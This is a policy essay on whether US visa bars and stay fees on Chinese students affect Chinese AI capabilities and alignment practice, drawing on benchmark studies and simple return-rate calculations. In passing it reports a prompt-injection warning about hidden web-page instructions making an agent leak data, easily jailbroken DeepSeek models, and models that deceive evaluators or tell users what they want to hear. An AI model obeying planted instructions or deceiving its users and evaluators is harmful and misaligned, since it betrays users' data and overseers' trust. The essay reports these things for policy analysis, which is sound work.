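Many of the safety measures Chinese companies haven't adopted also require little skill. The Future of Life Institute advised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to publish a full safety framework and set up a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and DeepSeek still had none in mid-2026. A competent team could have drafted one from public examples in a few weeks. DeepSeek's models were only about eight months behind in capability, so a shortage of tacit knowledge is unlikely to explain a delay of nearly three years in publishing a framework.

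Companies with easy access to American safety researchers can also do badly. xAI is based near San Francisco and could hire from OpenAI, Anthropic or any leading university, yet the Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. If know-how were the main constraint, xAI should have done much better than Z.ai, but it did slightly worse. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development, some citing what competitors might do.

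Regulation also explains part of the pattern. Chinese rules closely govern what chatbots say to the public. Under a 2024 national technical standard, companies should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, test their models on at least 1,000 of them, and get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. Companies have learned to pass such tests. Current harms was the strongest category for both Z.ai and Alibaba, which finished ahead of Meta in it. The Institute's reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected regulation rather than the companies' own initiative.

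China's latest safety framework names risks such as a model deceiving its evaluators, but it does not set developers' duties by how capable their models are, as SemiAnalysis noted. Officials can react quickly to harms in ordinary use. In March 2026, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the AI agent OpenClaw into leaking data, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. But no rule requires companies to look for comparable dangers before releasing a model.

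The state also discourages openness. Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities its model had found, then took it down and said it would publish future findings through state databases. The company may be following rules about who sees the results, but an outsider could mistake the list's removal for a lack of skill.

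ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes a shortage of paid AI safety work in China. The article estimates that Western donors give $250–600 million a year to AI safety, while independent safety work in China has "basically no money". A 2016 law restricts foreign funding, and Chinese donors prefer established causes such as education and health. The author met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but could find almost no jobs outside poorly funded doctoral programmes and a few state bodies.

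Those state bodies mostly do other work. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, began in February 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). ChinaTalk describes it as a network of people employed elsewhere, without its own budget or staff. One member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invites companies to register for safety evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The academy is a think tank under MIIT, the ministry that supervises the Seven Sons defence universities. A consular officer might therefore be wary of the academy's staff, one of the few groups in China whose job is to test models for safety.

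Incentives do not explain everything. Business customers have good reason to avoid a model that strangers can turn against them, yet DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak and hijack in 2025. Making a model resist such attacks takes skill, and a shortage of skilled people may have contributed to the problem. A shortage of computing power, or a decision to use what there was on capabilities, may also have contributed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a team doesn't know how to run a good test or hasn't bothered to.

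Recent behaviour suggests that companies close some gaps once they have a reason to. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in September 2026, and by late October Moonshot had moved to curb offensive cyber work by Kimi, according to Concordia AI. Moonshot acted within about three months of the British and American test, which is too little time to train a new group of safety researchers abroad, although it could have hired people who already had the skills.

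If incentives are the main problem, Lin's return might do less for AI safety in China than her skills suggest. A Chinese company would readily pay her to make its models better at coding, but she might struggle to find anyone who would pay her to look for reasons to delay releasing them. If she doesn't use her safety skills, they won't protect anyone or spread to her colleagues.

A returnee could also change what her employer wants. Someone who has watched an American team find a serious failure a week before launch may be more persuasive than a translated safety framework. This is the best argument that returnees matter even where know-how is not scarce, but it depends on how much influence they have, and a new graduate usually has little.

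### The missing evidence on returnees

No public study or company account appears to show that a returnee changed a Chinese developer's safety work. The closest candidate is Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. He earned a doctorate at the University of Colorado and worked for IBM in the United States until 2017. Under him, the laboratory has become one of China's main centres of safety research. It accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database of Chinese frontier safety research. Zhou also chairs the working group that writes China's AI safety standards. ChinaTalk calls the group arguably the most consequential AI safety body in the country.

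His career fits the claim that American experience helps, but can't prove it. He left IBM before anyone had trained a large chatbot on human feedback, so he must have learned today's alignment methods after he returned to China. He might have built the same programme if he had never left, and the government's interest in AI safety probably helped him as much as anything he learned at IBM.

Moonshot is a less encouraging case. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, yet the safeguards on Kimi K3 failed in the government test. His research there focused on making language models more capable, so he may never have learned much alignment practice. An American degree is very weak evidence that a returnee knows how to test a model for danger.

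Someone can also learn about foreign safety expectations without an American degree, by working on a Chinese company's foreign products. In August 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who had overseen platform responsibility and livestreaming, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). But the department grew out of a team that collected and cleaned training data, and experience of moderating livestreams differs from knowing when to distrust an evaluation.

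Ideas about risk can also spread in print. On 30 September 2026, Zeng Yi explained the catastrophic risks of superintelligence to Party officials in *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, and argued that nobody should develop it until it is controllable. International researchers had been making the same arguments for a decade. Officials who read the article might demand safety tests, although engineers could not learn from it how to run them.

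Researchers could look for the missing evidence with fairly little effort. The Hoover Institution has already traced the careers of DeepSeek's authors. Researchers could do the same for the authors in Concordia's database and check whether those with American experience are more common in safety research than in capabilities research, and whether companies publish more safety tests after hiring them. This would miss unpublished work. It also would not establish that the hiring caused any increase in testing, because companies may hire returnees after deciding to take safety seriously.

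## Weighing the two effects for each kind of measure

A returnee who improves a Chinese company's alignment work may also improve its products. If the skills for both overlapped completely, a rule that kept one out of China would keep out the other equally, and there would be no separate safety effect to weigh. The overlap seems large for training on human feedback and much smaller for finding a model's failures.

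On plausible figures, refusing visas to Chinese students slows Chinese AI only if many more of them would have returned to China than the best available sample suggests. Pushing out US-trained graduates sends both AI development and safety skills to China.

### Where alignment and capabilities overlap

Human-feedback training made OpenAI's 2022 models better products as well as better behaved. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that contractors preferred the trained models to a far larger one, and that the trained models gave more appropriate answers and followed explicit constraints more reliably. A company would want those improvements even if it cared nothing about safety.

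In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how common this overlap is. They scored 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. A single factor explained about 71% of the differences between the models' scores, so they used it as a capabilities score. They then checked whether models that ranked high on this score also ranked high on safety tests. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

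| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Answers that people, or an AI judge, prefer | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Knowing everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 |

The capabilities tests correlated with one another at only about 0.68 on average, so several of the "safety" tests measured capability as well as an ordinary capabilities test did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability.

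These figures compare finished models, so they don't show what one researcher's skill would add to a Chinese company. But they do suggest where Lin would matter. A more capable model will probably score better on moral knowledge and misconceptions whether or not the company hires her. Greater capability won't make the model resistant to jailbreaks, so someone has to work on that deliberately. That work also seems to give away the least capability.

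In a later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. One widely used test of social bias ranked them more like a reasoning test than like other tests of bias. "Safety" therefore covers several quantities, which can overlap with capability to different degrees.

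Even the scoring rule can change the answer. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. The official score correlated at 0.76 with a standard test of knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly labeled safe correlated at only 0.16. The official score was also flawed because a model that labels every record unsafe scores 2*u*/(1 + *u*), where *u* is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge *u* was 0.527, so this useless strategy scored 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

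Wang and colleagues were independent researchers with a small sample, and they call their analysis exploratory. Two of their safety scores appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the pattern disappeared when they looked at 18. Ren and colleagues' results could mislead in the same way, since they cover only 26 models, all from 2024 or earlier. But two other studies also suggest that greater capability does not by itself make models safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to act dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores on biological risks.

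Some safety training makes a model less capable. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training reasoning models to be safer made them less accurate on reasoning tests, and that the method that restored more safety also reduced accuracy more. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" as the fall in reasoning performance after safety training and proposes a way to avoid it. If Lin took home a method that lowered reasoning performance, she would add little to Chinese capabilities, but her employer would have a reason not to use it. Her employer would be more likely to train its models for safety if she knew how to avoid the tax.

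More alignment skill in China also has risks. A model that reliably does what its developer wants will also do so when the developer wants to censor people, as *Position* (2026) warns. The paper is discussing alignment methods in general, and it still opposes stopping alignment research, because badly aligned models can also hurt people. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), whether alignment work increases misuse is an empirical question, and the answer depends on circumstances. Someone who fears the Chinese state more than accidents might therefore welcome better testing in China but not better control over what models say.

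### Which safety topics rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared four areas of research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* For each area, they asked whether working together would advance AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. Two areas looked easier to share:

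- **Verification.** Researchers develop ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. This rarely makes a model more capable, although inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, and a rival could hide a flaw in a jointly built tool.
- **Protocols.** Countries agree on written procedures, such as when to stop a release or what counts as an AI incident. These mostly set down what everyone already knows.

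Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations looked riskier. Computers that two countries share for safety experiments can also train other models. Evaluations can require secrets about weapons or cyber defences, and the techniques for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities may also draw out its useful ones. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, helps testers find out what it can do but also improves its answers on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that these two areas are harder, not that rivals should avoid them.

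This is a problem for anyone who hopes students will carry safety skills to China. Deciding when a model is fit to release belongs partly with protocols, but the rest of alignment practice, running evaluations and finding failures, belongs in the riskier group. A joint project can also keep to one topic, whereas Lin's doctorate would teach her much that is unrelated to safety.

### How many students would have to return

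The earlier calculation about Lin assumed that she would stay in China if the consulate refused her. In a group of refused students, some would go elsewhere, so the calculation also needs *k*, the share who end up working in China. As before, *h* is what each student would add to Chinese capabilities without American training, *g* is the extra that the training would add, and *p* is the share who would have returned after it.

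If the United States refuses *N* students, China gets *N* × *k* × *h* from them. If it admits them, China gets *N* × *p* × (*h* + *g*). The bar therefore lowers Chinese capabilities only if

*k* × *h* < *p* × (*h* + *g*),

which is the same as

*g*/*h* > *k*/*p* − 1.

These values are illustrative, not estimates from any study. Here *k* is 0.7, close to the share of leading AI researchers with Chinese first degrees who work in China, and *p* is 0.1, the share of Chinese researchers at American institutions in 2019 who had moved to Chinese ones by 2025. American training would then have to add more than six times what a researcher could have contributed without it, or only 0.4 times that contribution if half of the students would have returned.

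The effect on alignment practice depends on how much of it students could learn in China. The table shows the effect of refusing 1,000 students, assuming that American training would double their capabilities skill and that they could learn a tenth as much alignment practice in China as in the United States. The capabilities column counts researchers trained in China, and the last column counts researchers with full American alignment practice.

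| Share who would have returned | Training must add more than | Change in Chinese capabilities | Change in Chinese alignment practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 times *h* | +500 | −30 |
| 30% | 1.3 times *h* | +100 | −230 |
| 50% | 0.4 times *h* | −300 | −430 |

If few of the barred students would have returned to China, the visa bar makes Chinese AI more capable, which undermines the security case for it. The bar also withholds very little alignment practice from China, so the safety case against it is weak too. Both cases are much stronger if half the students would have returned.

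With these numbers, the bar reduces China's AI capabilities only if more than 35% of the students would have returned, but it reduces alignment practice there if more than 7% would have. If the return rate is between the two, the bar leaves China with more capable AI and less skill at testing it. The 10% to 30% that seemed a fair guess for someone like Lin falls within that range.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that students learn only a tenth as much alignment practice in China as in the US. This may be too pessimistic, since Chinese teams already find serious failures in their own models. If students could learn half as much at home, then at a 10% return rate, refusing 1,000 of them would leave China with 350 researchers' worth of alignment practice instead of 100. The restriction would then increase China's skill at both building and testing AI systems, and the safety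 case against it would disappear. That case holds only if American training matters more for testing AI systems than for building them, which no one has measured.

### What the calculation leaves out

The largest omission is probably the effect on American research. If 1,000 refused students would have stayed as often as the Chinese researchers in the 2019 sample, the United States loses about 870 trained researchers. Universities could fill some of the places with other applicants, and the loss for those places would be the difference in ability between the two groups. That difference could be large in AI, where many of the strongest applicants are Chinese.

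Returnees also teach, and half of the ten who went back became professors. If each returnee doubled her own skill and raised the output of ten colleagues by a fifth, she would add four times as much as a researcher trained in China. The bar would then slow Chinese AI if more than 17.5% of those barred would have returned, instead of 35%. A good teacher could also spread alignment practice this way, if her university or employer wanted it.

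The calculation also leaves out people who stay in the United States but work with colleagues in China. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers and has kept that position. American researchers still write most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors. Lin, in California, could write a paper on testing with a friend in Beijing without revealing how her employer trains its models. A bar on students would gradually reduce such partnerships, including those that share mostly safety work.

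The value of *k* is also uncertain, because the group used to estimate it includes returnees as well as people who never left. Refused students had already tried to leave, so they may be more willing than most to try another country, as many Chinese students seem to have done after 2016. If *k* were 0.4, American training would have to add only three times *h* at a 10% return rate, and a third of *h* at 30%. This ignores anyone who later moved to China from a third country.

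The value of *p* comes from established researchers, so it is an even poorer fit for the students whom Proclamation 10043 affects. There seems to be no published return rate for graduates of China's defence universities. The US government could calculate one, since it knows whom it admitted before 2020 and which of them have left.

American training might well add six times *h* for a rare founder, but it is very unlikely to do so for a typical master's student.

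### Graduates who already have the training

Stay measures have no break-even point, because each extra graduate who goes to China adds to its capabilities. If a fee raised the return rate among 1,000 graduates from 10% to 20%, China would gain 100 more people. Under the same assumptions, they would bring as much skill in capabilities work as 200 researchers trained in China, along with all of their alignment practice. The United States would lose those 100 and anyone else who left for Canada or Europe.

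The effect on AI may be smaller than this example suggests, because a large AI company would probably pay $103,265 to keep a researcher it wanted, though a start-up might not. The proposed OPT fees could affect more people, since universities would owe the fees before a graduate had proved her worth to an employer.

Fees on staying can also change who comes. A student who plans to go home after her degree has little reason to care about the price of an H-1B, but one who hopes to settle in California may study in Toronto instead. A larger share of the students who still come would then be people who always meant to return. A fee could therefore raise the return rate even if it pushed out no graduates.

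Revoking a visa halfway through a doctorate is probably even less likely to slow Chinese AI than refusing it at the start. Suppose full training doubles a researcher's skill, students have gained half of *g* when their visas are revoked, and 70% of those who lose their visas go on to work in China. Revocation then lowers Chinese capabilities only if more than 52.5% of the students would have returned to China after finishing, compared with 35% for a refusal.

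The next table gives the likely direction of each effect, assuming that the government could enforce every measure, that American training doubles capabilities skill, and that most graduates would otherwise stay.

| Measure | Chinese capabilities | Chinese alignment practice | US research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 | Probably a slight rise, but a fall if the students it stops return unusually often | A fall if China teaches much less of it, otherwise little change or a rise | Loses those who would have stayed |
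| A ban on all Chinese students | A larger rise, though it would stop a few future founders from training in America | The same as for Proclamation 10043, on a larger scale | A large loss |
| Revocations during a degree | A rise | Unclear: more people go back, but with less training | Loses students after investing in them |
| $100,000 fee on workers hired from abroad | A slight rise, because engineers who would have left stay in China | Little change | Companies and universities lose experienced recruits |
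| $103,265 H-1B fee and OPT fees | A rise | A rise | Loses trained graduates |
| Four-year limit on stays | Probably a rise | Probably a rise | Loses some students late in their doctorates |

Stay measures are the only ones that seem likely, under most assumptions, to increase alignment practice in China. Nobody appears to defend them on that ground, and they would be an inefficient way to do it, because the same engineers would also bring China their skill at making AI more capable.

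### Narrower options

Screening by field is the most obvious alternative. Proclamation 10043 nominally does this already, and Tom Cotton's bill would have done so too, but neither separates safety research from other AI work. No prominent advocate seems to have proposed a visa exemption for safety research, although work by Bucknall and colleagues suggests which topics such an exemption might cover.

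Such an exemption would be easy to abuse. Ren and colleagues describe how researchers can present capabilities work as safety work to win grants, and a visa would be a stronger incentive than a grant. The consular officer would have to judge a research plan that experts might disagree about. Lin, at twenty-two, may also not know what she will specialise in, and she would be free to change subject after her degree.

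Short exchanges for safety researchers would be easier to control. The scientists at the 2024 International Dialogues meeting in Beijing called for visiting researcher programmes, and Jeffrey Ding's history of nuclear cooperation gives the idea some support. A Chinese evaluator could spend three months at an American university helping to write a common standard for reporting AI incidents, and she would learn little there about how to train a frontier model. Bucknall and colleagues consider this kind of work relatively safe to share.

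A Chinese student might not learn much alignment practice in the US. An American company would be very unlikely to let her test an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, and if it did, she could also learn how to get better performance from such models. Her employer in China could ignore what she had learned, and Proclamation 10043 might keep her from entering the US at all.

Meetings in third countries do not require American visas. At a meeting of the International Dialogues in Venice, Western and Chinese academics recommended research on verification. The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Experts from both countries also worked on the 2024 interim version of the International AI Safety Report.

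People meeting for a few days in Venice can agree on a definition or a principle, but that is too little time to learn how an experienced team questions a good test result. Governments and companies also tend to use international standards to favour their own industries, so talks about protocols can turn to trade.

### The government dialogue

The newest option is already under way. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions of the plan side by side. The wording is nearly the same, though the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for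 AI, and the Chinese State Council called it AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen during a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. If officials do exchange such practices, some knowledge about testing could reach China without any students moving between the two countries.

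VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that outside experts expect less. They think the governments might agree on how to notify each other of incidents but would not discuss technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump does not want to share America's lead, and China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

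Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one warns the other, he said. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

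EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that just before the Shenzhen summit, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether the two sides have exchanged any testing methods since. A warning system could limit the damage from an accident without such an exchange, but a Chinese company would not learn from it how to prevent one.

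For the two countries to share much alignment practice, engineers would have to join the talks, and visa rules could then matter again. Proclamation 10043 applies to F and J visas, so it could stop a tester from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology from spending three months at an American university to learn how its researchers work, but it would not stop a Chinese official from coming to Washington on another visa for two days of meetings.
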